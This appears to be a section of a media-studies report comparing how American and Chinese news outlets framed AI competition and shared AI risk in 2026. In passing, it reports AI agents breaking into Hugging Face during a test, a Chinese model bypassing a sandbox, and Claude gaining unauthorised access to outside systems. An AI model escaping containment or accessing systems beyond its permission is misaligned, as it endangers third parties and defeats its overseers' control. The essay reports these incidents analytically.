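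These documents concern the whole relationship, so they can't show when AI news changed. They also don't show that American words caused the Chinese response. American officials may have been reacting to Chinese conduct, such as industrial subsidies, that a study of statements would miss, and Beijing may have been reacting more to tariffs than to speeches about them. But the order of events makes it less likely that Chinese propagandists invented the hostile image and Americans merely answered it.

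### Where they do not match

American outlets criticise their own side far more than Chinese outlets do. Piper and Pearman's list includes the words "exploitation" and "greed" without showing who is accused of them, but much North American AI news is about North American companies, so many of those stories probably criticise domestic companies. American journalists also uncovered many of the failures that Chinese outlets blame on American AI, while American outlets have no comparable supply of Chinese investigations to draw on.

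Chinese journalists do investigate AI at home. According to Sixth Tone, a state-owned English-language news site in Shanghai, they tend to focus on how it affects people's lives and work. American investigative reporters have focused more on discrimination, as in ProPublica's 2016 report that software used to help predict criminality was biased against Black people. Sixth Tone also writes that American and European outlets closely follow regulation and lawsuits against technology companies, while Chinese media seldom do so before officials have made a decision. If this is right, a Chinese reporter can more easily describe how an algorithm affects a worker than say what a ministry should do about it. But this is one writer's judgement, and nobody has counted stories about labour or privacy in matched samples from the two countries.

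Admiration for the rival's technology is probably lopsided too. Even hostile Chinese commentators measure Chinese models by how many months they are behind the best American ones. American writers seldom treat a Chinese lab as the standard to reach, but they praise Chinese models for being cheap, open and good enough for most purposes. A single code for "praises the rival" would hide the fact that the Chinese compliment is about who is ahead and the American one is about value for money. Chinese writers can also use admiration as a reason to work harder, while in Washington the popularity of Chinese models has become evidence of a threat.

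### What English-language samples leave out

Nearly all the counts above rely on English-language coverage. In Piper and Pearman's study, "China" means China Daily and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that supplied 58 percent of the Chinese sample's AI articles. "North America" includes Canada's Globe and Mail, but that matters much less, because leaving out any one newspaper barely changed the results.

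English-language outlets are convenient for researchers who can't read Chinese. State media are also valuable for research on bias because Chinese journalism is tightly controlled, according to *Seeing Bias at a Glance* (2025), which examines sentiment on the English-language sites of CGTN, China Daily, the Global Times and Xinhua. Such a sample shows China's message to the world, but it can't represent the Chinese press as a whole.

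The error probably overstates conflict. In *Xi–Biden Summit coverage*, Zhang and Shaw (2024) compared reports of the two presidents' meeting in November 2023. People's Daily, in Chinese, and China Daily, in English, both portrayed the summit positively. People's Daily concentrated on agreement and cooperation, whereas China Daily also covered the disputes, using conflict frames in line with Western news conventions. Lupano found a similar gap in coverage of DeepSeek, with a more assertive tone in the Italian edition of People's Daily than in the Chinese edition. A study that compares the New York Times with China Daily may therefore find more symmetry than one that compares it with People's Daily, partly because China Daily has adopted Western news conventions.

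This isn't a reliable correction factor. Beijing Daily's Chinese-language response to Dario Amodei's essay was as harsh as anything state outlets published in English. Two studies can suggest the direction of the error but not its size for AI news, and the error could easily be different for commercial outlets such as 36Kr.

Language is no longer much of an obstacle. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages, though it tracks themes and tone, not the roles of countries. Well-matched samples are scarce. Such a sample would compare similar kinds of outlets, drawing on party newspapers and commercial sites in Chinese and on national newspapers, wire services and partisan sites in English. It would cover the same events on both sides and include some uneventful weeks.

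### Is "mirror image" a false equivalence?

The strongest objection to comparing frame counts is that the two countries' journalists are not equally free to contradict their governments. American reporters can, and often do. A Chinese editor who contradicts the foreign ministry on a sensitive subject risks losing the outlet's place on the list of approved news sources, or worse. On this view, calling their stories mirror images wrongly equates wording a reporter chose with text an editor printed as received.

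The objection also has a statistical side. Lingua Sinica describes People's Daily as "a political signalling platform rather than a space for news or discussion", and says that its formal, repetitive language therefore suits word counts. Those counts measure what the party leadership wants to signal. If an official notice produces 300 nearly identical stories on Chinese websites that present China as the defender, a researcher could report 300 observations of a single decision. American stories aren't fully independent either, because many outlets reprint wire reports. A careful study would count each set of copies once and report separately how widely it spread.

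A researcher can measure how similar two sets of stories are without claiming that their writers were equally free or that the stories are equally accurate. Bronfenbrenner's mirror image concerns what people believe about the other country. A Chinese reader who believes that Washington wants to hold China back may support retaliation whether the idea came from a censor's instruction or from an independent columnist. The content of the stories therefore matters for predicting how the two publics will react to the next accusation, even if one press had much less choice about what it published.

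Coding the roles would also show the difference the objectors care about. In the invented example, A's press blamed its own country in 12 of 80 stories and B's press in none. A similar gap in real coverage would be evidence of how differently the two systems work, and a count of frames alone would miss it. The gap wouldn't explain the zero, since an editor who agrees with the government and one who fears it can publish the same story. The historian Timothy Weston points out that the party monitors, steers and disrupts informal online discussion with considerable success, yet much opinion still circulates there with a high degree of independence. Comparing official media with that discussion would help to distinguish agreement from fear.

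The reply does not justify every use of "mirror image." To many people, the phrase suggests that the truth must lie halfway between the two accounts, and no count of stories can support that. "Reversed roles" would be safer because it refers only to the stories.

A high figure also means different things in the two countries. If 70 percent of Chinese official stories present China as the defender, that mostly confirms that the party's system for directing the news works. The same figure for American newspapers would be more surprising, because their reporters were free to write something else. It could mean that the accusations against China are largely true, or that reporters were following officials, as Bennett's indexing hypothesis predicts. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to check whether American outlets questioned accusations before any prominent official did, in cases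 where later evidence undermined those accusations.

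## When the news presents AI danger as shared

American and Chinese reporters sometimes describe AI as a danger to both countries. In 2026 they did so mainly when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, or after an AI system got out of its developers' control.

A clear American example of shared-risk framing appeared on 29 September, five days after the two presidents held talks at the White House. Max Zahn began ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) with two Anthropic researchers, one who had resigned over safety and another who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 percent. Zahn then wrote that an extinction event, which some critics fear, would devastate China and the United States along with the rest of humanity.

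The article then turns to competition, which analysts said made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also said AI was valuable for global competition. The idea of a shared danger comes from Zahn and the analysts. Of the powerful people quoted, Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei talk about China getting ahead, while Xi calls for AI to stay under human control.

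### What the summits produced

The two governments have been talking about AI since 2024, with modest results:

- In May 2024 their officials met in Geneva for the first government talks on AI. They issued no joint statement.
- In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published an AI plan called "Winning the Race".
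- In October 2025 Trump and Xi met in South Korea and talked mostly about trade.
- In May 2026 they met in Beijing and agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).
- In September 2026, in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The AP reported this in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
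- In November 2026 they met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

None of these steps limits what a company may train or release. The incident channel could still be valuable. For example, if an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would need to know within hours whether it was an attack or an accident. But AP reported that the Chinese statement on the channel was one page long and gave few details.

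The White House presented the May meeting chiefly as a commercial success. It promised results for American workers, farmers and industry in the full title of its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Academics paid more attention to AI. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) published the view that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework". Specialists in DigiChina's Stanford forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were more guarded and wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

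By September AI was prominent in both countries' reports. AP put the AI channel ahead of trade and the military in its headline, although most of the article concerned tariffs, coal, rare earths and Iran. Xinhua gave AI its own paragraph, after trade and before Taiwan, in its account of the White House talks, which the business outlet Yicai reprinted in full. In that paragraph, Xi says the two countries can exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and jointly prevent its misuse, and Trump says AI concerns the future of humanity. A Chinese reader of this account would have seen the American president agreeing with Xi that AI was a serious matter.

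Reports in English tended to present the shared interest as limited by rivalry. The line under ABC's headline was "AI poses a shared risk for the countries, but competition looms". Xi put more weight on cooperation, saying that the two countries compete but can cooperate even more. This difference is partly one of genre, because ABC's report was assessing a summit, while Xinhua was relaying what a leader said at one and would not have added that competition made his hopes unrealistic.

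### Shenzhen in two accounts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the military agreement on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These commitments are very different, because "any" would cover every drone's choice of target, while "major" might cover only the start of an offensive. Either would permit the Maven system that US forces used in Iran, if Amodei is right that a human makes the final decision.

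Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. He therefore presented autonomous weapons as a danger to both countries, but Chinese models as a danger to the United States. These views are compatible, and Reuters reported both, along with his remarks on chip restrictions. It also noted in its first sentence that the agreement came "even as the two countries compete for AI supremacy".

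Xinhua's report of the same meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi's remarks include one sentence on AI, at the end of a long paragraph about Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. He says the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Bessent's account may still be accurate, because official summaries leave out a great deal, and the part he described may have been more newsworthy. But someone who relied on Xinhua would not have learned that Trump had agreed to human control in military decisions.

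Other official outlets could add little. Science and Technology Daily posted Xinhua's text on its website within seven minutes, under the same headline. Its editors left the sentence on AI where Xinhua had put it, though a science newspaper might be expected to lead with it.

The two governments also differed over what to call the technology. According to the White House, they agreed in September to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In Xinhua's November text, Trump names "super intelligence" (超级智能) as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy, while Xi still says "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

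The technology site TechRadar was more sceptical than Reuters about the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how it would work. It is right to ask how any such promise would work in practice, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is "involved" only formally.

Editors outside the two countries put more emphasis on the contrast between the presidents. In September, *'Under human control'* (2026), in Singapore's The Business Times, described Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews followed two months later with *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both headlines present Xi as the cautious leader and Trump as the obstacle, which is fair to what the two men said in public. Bloomberg quoted Trump telling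 foreign leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The headlines are less informative about what either would do, because Xi's appeal didn't commit China to anything specific.

### 失控: loss of control in Chinese

The usual Chinese term for an AI system escaping human control is 失控 (*shikong*), which also describes a skidding car. The word for what such a system threatens, 安全 (*anquan*), is less precise because it means both "safety" and "security". When Xi mentions AI 安全 risks, he could mean AI systems escaping control, American hackers or both. On 13 September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI 安全. An English translator could render this as a call for AI safety, although Chen was describing a danger from a rival country.

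Chinese regulators have also written about loss of control in the stricter sense, as Reuters reported in a September explainer carried by The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The first AI Safety Governance Framework, overseen by China's internet regulator and dated September 2024, acknowledged that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In Version 2.0, a year later, the scenario had the AI make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it began to gather resources. That version also added "preventing loss of control" to the principles of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

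This language is very direct for a Chinese government document, and a worried American researcher could have written it. It also differs from what Van Noort found in Chinese state-aligned media in 2024, where AI almost never appeared as a risk. Official thinking may have changed, or regulators may simply be discussing catastrophe in technical documents while newspapers continue to celebrate AI.

The regulator has since moved on to more ordinary controls. In May 2026, it and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from their agents' improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. This is a more modest concern than a machine seeking power, and includes an agent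 deleting the wrong database.

Reuters published its explainer just after Anthropic researchers warned about extinction and ten days before the White House summit. Without those two events, it might not have run a story on these facts, some of which were two years old.

Chinese scientists disagree about how serious the danger is. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, have joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in public warnings through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. But Liu Zhiyuan, a professor at Tsinghua University, told China Newsweek in July 2026 that people overestimate the risk of losing control and that AI is still essentially a tool. Neither the warnings nor a single interview with a sceptic shows how much space Chinese newspapers give to such warnings.

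### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. For Chinese editors, this was a real loss of control at an American company, and a Chinese model had helped investigate it.

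The Global Times covered it for domestic readers on 22 July in a column titled *前所未有的人工智能失控事故！中方救场* (roughly, "Unprecedented AI loss-of-control accident! China comes to the rescue"). The columnist, who writes as 耿直哥 ("Straight-Talking Brother"), begins with Americans who are horrified to discover that something like *The Terminator* has happened in America, and even more surprised that Chinese AI has saved the day. The column then accuses OpenAI of using its own accident to advertise its models' skill at finding security flaws. It ends with American internet users who want OpenAI to learn from the open spirit of Chinese models.

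The column presents the danger as American and doesn't suggest that a Chinese laboratory's agents might do the same. It mentions that an OpenAI executive had warned a few days earlier that China's increasingly powerful open models would lead to loss of control, and it treats the break-in as a rebuttal. Each side therefore blamed loss of control on the other's way of releasing models. The rebuttal is weak because an accident with a closed model doesn't show that open ones are safe, though the accident does make the executive's warning look badly timed.

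A day later the same newspaper ran a different version for foreign readers. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) keeps the American failure and the Chinese help, and adds that cross-border risks make international cooperation "vital for security". The last expert quoted, Liu Dian of Fudan University, proposes that the two countries work together on monitoring risks and responding to security incidents. Between the accident and that proposal, the article covers Chinese models' share of downloads, American startups' opposition to a ban and a foreign ministry spokesman's remarks on politicising technology. A reader could reasonably take it as a case for cooperation on safety or against restricting Chinese models.

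The word "rescue" is also too strong. The Chinese-language column says Hugging Face "successfully" defused the intrusion with Zhipu's help. The English article quotes a Reuters report that the company had used the model "to rein in a rogue agent", which gives this stronger version some support from a Western news agency. But the same article later says, as does Reuters' September explainer, that the model was used to analyse data from the attack. This was useful forensic work, but very different from stopping a rogue agent. People's Daily Online softened the claim for Japanese readers on 23 July, in a story whose headline closely resembles the Global Times one but gives Chinese AI only "a part" in settling matters.

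Yicai came closest to presenting AI as a shared danger. In *模型自主发动攻击，OpenAI遭遇史上首次评测失控事故* ("Model attacks on its own as OpenAI suffers the first loss-of-control accident in an evaluation"), Lü (2026) reported the industry's view that more capable models pose a greater potential threat and that autonomous AI attacks may become a permanent risk. Lü also quoted the security researcher Guan Aonan, who thought China could learn from American laboratories' decision to weaken their models' hacking skills and monitor users more closely. The Global Times ridiculed these safeguards as rigid on the same day.

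China Newsweek expressed less concern about extinction and more about everyday use. Its article reported Liu's doubts and warned that people used to worry about what AI got wrong but must now worry about what it does. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), an opinion piece in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, combined the Global Times' headline with a call for nations to manage growing risks together.

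| Outlet | Whose problem | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Global Times, in Chinese | America's | OpenAI should learn from open Chinese models |
| Yicai | The whole industry's | Manage uncertainty and learn from American safeguards |
| Global Times, in English | America's, with risks that cross borders | Cooperate, and stop restricting Chinese models |
| China Newsweek | Everyone who uses agents | Pay attention to what agents do |
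| South China Morning Post, opinion | America's closed models and every country | Cooperate between nations |

Chinese outlets therefore reported both an American failure and a common danger, though seldom with equal emphasis. The business outlet wrote for readers who may have to defend a company network, to whom the attacker's nationality hardly matters. The Global Times mentioned the common danger when writing for foreigners but not when writing for its domestic audience. Five articles are too few to establish a rule, but if the Chinese government were using state media to prepare the public for an agreement with Washington, one would expect the opposite.

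It soon became harder to present the danger as purely American. In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software) at Britain's AI Security Institute, Reuters reported. Thorbecke (2026) took up the subject in an October column for Bloomberg Opinion, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* The column argues that the United States and China should both slow down and that their companies and researchers need direct channels for sharing safety information, although its headline could easily belong to an article about a Chinese threat. It also notes a warning in a newer Chinese safety framework that AI development may begin to accelerate itself.

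### Cooperation on what terms?

Chinese calls for cooperation on AI often combine several goals. One is protection from catastrophe, which would require incident reports, shared tests or limits on dangerous systems. Another is a right to develop, meaning access to chips and an end to American restrictions. Chinese officials also want a larger say in the world's rules for AI. A Chinese article may move between these goals in a single paragraph, as one by Chen and colleagues did in July.

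In his September remarks, for example, Xi said that the two countries can cooperate on AI and added that each should develop its strengths "instead of guarding against each other" (而不是相互设防). American officials call the chip rules a safeguard, so they could reasonably hear this as a request to drop the rules. His next sentence is about exchanging views on risk and preventing misuse.

Commentators further from the leadership were blunter. In July, after Reuters reported that AI talks were coming, Asia Times (2026) surveyed Chinese reactions and found that state media and columnists explained the talks as a sign of American fear. "The United States' panic makes sense," said a Global Times commentary, which predicted that China would earn its due standing in shaping AI's rules. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, expected the talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chen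 said China really cared about access to technology and easier export controls, and that Washington would concede neither.

Chen Xia's forecast was fairly accurate. The September summit produced a channel and a date for further talks, and in November Washington tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen meeting. But the columnist's list of what China cares about omits survival. The safety frameworks evidently treat loss of control as important enough to plan for. And a government interested only in propaganda would have had little reason to impose duties on Chinese companies, as the agent guidelines do.

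The motives can also coexist. A Chinese official might sincerely fear runaway AI and also believe that chip controls make agreement impossible, because no government shares its safety problems with a country trying to hold it back. Amodei's September essay similarly mixed concern for safety with rivalry. An American who dismisses Xi's concern for safety because it serves China's interests would have to dismiss Amodei's for the same reason.

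A fairer test is what each side offers to give up, and neither has offered much. According to Reuters, China has not matched Anthropic's proposal for independent monitors inside AI companies, although its standards let developers commission outside assessments. The United States has not offered to ease its chip export controls. Reporters in both countries could ask about these concessions at every summit, and readers would learn more from that than from further coverage of whether the two leaders got on.

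### When an American company slows down

Amodei's appeal of 12 September gave American reporters a chance to write about AI danger without accusing China, but within a day their coverage had returned to China. A reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, and Trump replied that the United States was ahead and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported his answer for the AP in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, whose full headline ends with Trump not wanting "to cede edge to China".

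Amodei and Trump had already brought China into the discussion. Amodei had said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead, and Trump had gone further, arguing that winning would help deal with the risks. Trump also blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" bringing up things that wouldn't happen. AP's Superville and Tang corrected part of this account by pointing out that pioneers of the industry had raised the same concerns. They also reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with Amodei.

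The Global Times seized on Trump's answer. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) asked whether "crowning a winner would make shared AI risks any less real", and replied that it clearly would not. A winner "cannot escape safety risks", according to one subheading. This is the plainest statement of shared danger in the Chinese official coverage described here. It is a good argument, because if an AI system escapes control, it makes little difference to the victims which country was ahead.

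Chen presents the risk as shared, but all the article's examples of danger come from American companies, so only the Americans appear to create it. Chen lists four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems, misuse catalogued in Anthropic's threat report, and OpenAI's announcement that a new model had reached its critical threshold for cyber capability. The article omits Kimi K3's escape in Britain the previous month. It then quotes Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, who says that China is developing and governing AI in parallel.

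Trump's tone had softened by early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Taken literally, this is a looser condition than his September one, which was to keep the lead. A rule that delayed American laboratories by a few months might meet it. But the remark was casual, and Trump was still judging safety rules by their effect on the race. A rule that bound both countries equally would meet the condition, since it needn't change who was ahead.

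On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It is not yet clear how the press in either country covered the delay, or whether American reporters again responded by bringing up China. September's coverage is therefore the better guide for now. In that coverage, the president and Amodei, in his own proposal, both raised the objection about China before any columnist raised it.

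## Whether race framing crowds out shared risk

People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety often complain that talk of a race leaves too little room for the subject. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Applied to the news, the complaint could mean three things:

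- Outlets publish fewer shared-risk stories because they publish more race stories.
- Shared-risk stories make up a smaller share of AI coverage, even if outlets publish as many as before.
- Stories mention the danger, but the race decides what they recommend doing about it.

### Number, share and conclusion

Suppose a newspaper publishes 3,000 stories a month. In January, 100 of them are about AI, and 10 of those present catastrophe as a danger to both countries. A Chinese company then releases a surprisingly good model, and by June the newspaper is publishing three times as many AI stories.

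| Invented figures | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| AI stories | 100 | 300 |
| Shared-risk stories | 10 | 12 |
| Shared-risk stories as a share of AI stories | 10% | 4% |
| Shared-risk stories as a share of all stories | 0.33% | 0.4% |

The number of shared-risk stories has grown and their share of the whole newspaper has risen slightly, but their share of AI coverage has fallen by more than half. Someone who reads the whole newspaper now sees two more warnings a month, while someone who reads five AI stories a week used to see a warning about every two weeks and now sees one about every five weeks.

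None of these figures shows what the stories conclude. In his January 2025 farewell address, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), President Biden warned that AI could "spawn new threats" without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. Someone coding stories for mentions of danger would count a report of that speech as a warning, though a reader might well conclude from it that the US should develop AI faster.

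Coders could separate the two by asking whether an article would recommend the same thing if the rival country did not exist. An article calling for independent safety tests still would, but one calling for faster data centre construction so that the safer country wins would not.

### Limited space and competing frames

The idea that one subject drives out another is an old one in media research. Scholars of agenda-setting study how the media influence which issues people consider important, and many had followed one issue at a time. In *Issue competition and attention distraction* (1992), Jian-Hua Zhu argued that this approach missed the competition among issues, since the public agenda has a limited "carrying capacity" and an issue can gain attention only at the expense of others.

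The simplest version of a zero-sum theory is an accounting rule. If R is the attention that goes to AI stories without a shared-risk frame, S the attention to shared risk and O the attention to everything else, a fixed total means that

ΔR + ΔS + ΔO = 0

where Δ stands for the change in each. In the invented newspaper, R rises by 198 stories, S rises by two and O falls by 200. The rule holds exactly, yet the growth in AI news has cost shared-risk coverage nothing, because the space came from other subjects. Zero-sum competition predicts fewer shared-risk stories only if editors take the space from AI coverage itself. That could easily happen at an outlet with one AI reporter, who can't spend the same week on a Chinese model and on an American laboratory's safety tests.

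Zhu tested a mathematical model on three issues then in the news and found that some competed for attention. Attention to one issue could also increase attention to another, without the reverse happening. Race coverage could therefore conceivably lead to more coverage of shared risk.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when people hear rival frames for the same issue. They ran experiments with adults and college students on two American controversies: how to manage urban growth and whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They found that a frame's influence depended more on its qualities than on how often people heard it.

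If that carries over to AI, the 288 other stories in June would not outweigh the 12 about shared risk just by outnumbering them. A single convincing account of how an AI system escaped its developers could influence readers more than a month of headlines about who is ahead. But the experimenters showed participants the rival frames, while a newspaper reader can miss all 12 shared-risk stories. The theory also concerns competition between frames in democracies. In China, a propaganda directive can remove even a convincing frame from the news altogether.

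### Other reasons for the imbalance

An outlet may publish very few shared-risk stories because there are few cooperative events to report, rather than because race framing displaces them. New models, chip rules and accusations arrive every few weeks, while the two presidents discussed AI only a few times in 2026. Coverage of shared risk rose around those meetings, which fits this explanation.

Even then, news of a planned meeting could appear in a story about the race. In July, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, by Seth and Quaggin in the South China Morning Post, mentioned that AI was on the agenda for the September summit, but the article was about which country Americans think is winning. A shortage of diplomacy also explains the lack of stories about cooperation better than the lack of stories about danger, because journalists can report on an accident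 or a researcher's worries without any diplomacy taking place.

Officials may also not raise shared risk, and Bennett's indexing hypothesis predicts that reporters will then mostly ignore it. But some officials do raise it. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Race framing did not keep shared risk out of politics in this case, but opponents used it to argue against Sanders's proposal.

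The remaining explanation is that the contest is real. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an essay in favour of cooperation, opens by citing Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence that China has become one of the world's leading AI powers. Reporters who ignored this would mislead their readers. Critics reply that the two countries are competing for different things. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Beijing has also made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI would need.

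Both can be right, because companies can compete hard over customers and test scores while their governments want different things from the technology. A real contest would explain why there are many race stories, but not why a story would describe a danger common to both countries and then recommend speeding up.

### Experiments on readers

Experiments can show how a message affects opinion because researchers decide at random who reads it. An early experiment tested arms-race messages in a survey of 2,000 Americans. Zhang and Dafoe drew on this survey in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and the survey's results on China appeared in 2019 in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

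Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- The arms-race article quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
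- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

The researchers then asked how much people agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. They also asked how much people agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

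Only the arms-race article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article had little effect, so this experiment provides no evidence that a race message turns Americans against cooperation. The common-humanity article, the closest of the three to shared-risk framing, also had little effect. The arms-race and common-humanity warnings differed in both speaker and appeal, so the experiment can't separate Musk's influence from the effect of omitting the appeal to humanity.

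A more basic limitation is that everyone, including people who saw no article, read about an arms race at the start. The experiment therefore compares the effects of additional messages and can't show what people would have thought if nobody had mentioned a race.

Many survey respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. On average, they weakly agreed with both the statement supporting competition and the one supporting cooperation. The correlation between the answers was only -0.05, where -1 would mean that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other. Of the several problems they were asked about, respondents thought cooperation was most likely on "value alignment", meaning AI whose goals match human values, and put the chance at 48 percent.

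In more recent experiments, reported in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) randomly reminded some Chinese internet users of either the AI competition with the United States or US sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The effect was stronger among men and college graduates, and the researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. The reminders also strengthened the belief that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI.

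This is probably the best evidence that thinking about the race can make people accept a risk they would otherwise avoid. But the risk was to privacy, which is much less serious than a catastrophe, and the experiment is older than its publication date suggests. Its registration, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (2021), lists fieldwork planned for May to September 2021, before ChatGPT made AI widely discussed.

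*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) combines an analysis of social media with two experiments. In one, messages about a foreign technological threat significantly lowered people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. The other gave people the same model but varied whether it was labelled as coming from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents. The abstract doesn't name the country, but its examples, including a domestic hardware company under sanctions, fit China.

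A Chinese reader who thinks this way might readily believe a warning that an American system is dangerous but find the same warning about a Chinese system much less convincing. Shared-risk framing requires readers to set aside who built the system, so it may be especially unpersuasive to this audience. However, Cheng measured feelings towards AI systems, not fear of catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a similar claim that stories about human extinction make people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, concern about these present harms stayed high even after dramatic warnings. A blog post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cites the result as support for a general rule that people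 who start to worry about one AI problem tend to worry about others.

The rule is reasonable for two dangers, since either one gives people a reason to be careful. But fear of losing to a rival can be a reason to take more risk. To test for crowding out, an experimenter would have to show people a race story, then measure how much they worry about catastrophe and what they would do about it. None of the experiments above did all of this.

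### Fear of AI and of falling behind

Americans still fear catastrophe after years of hearing about the AI race, although polls can't isolate the effect of race framing on that fear. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Later that month, 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

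Americans care about the competition as well. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or higher on a scale from zero to ten. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, general coverage of China may do more than AI coverage to create fear of a Chinese lead.

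American leadership in AI appears less important to the public when polls also ask about other goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important, although three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

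Race framing has evidently not eliminated Americans' fear of catastrophe, though that fear might have been greater without it. The autumn polls also came after the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's September warnings, which may have increased the fear.

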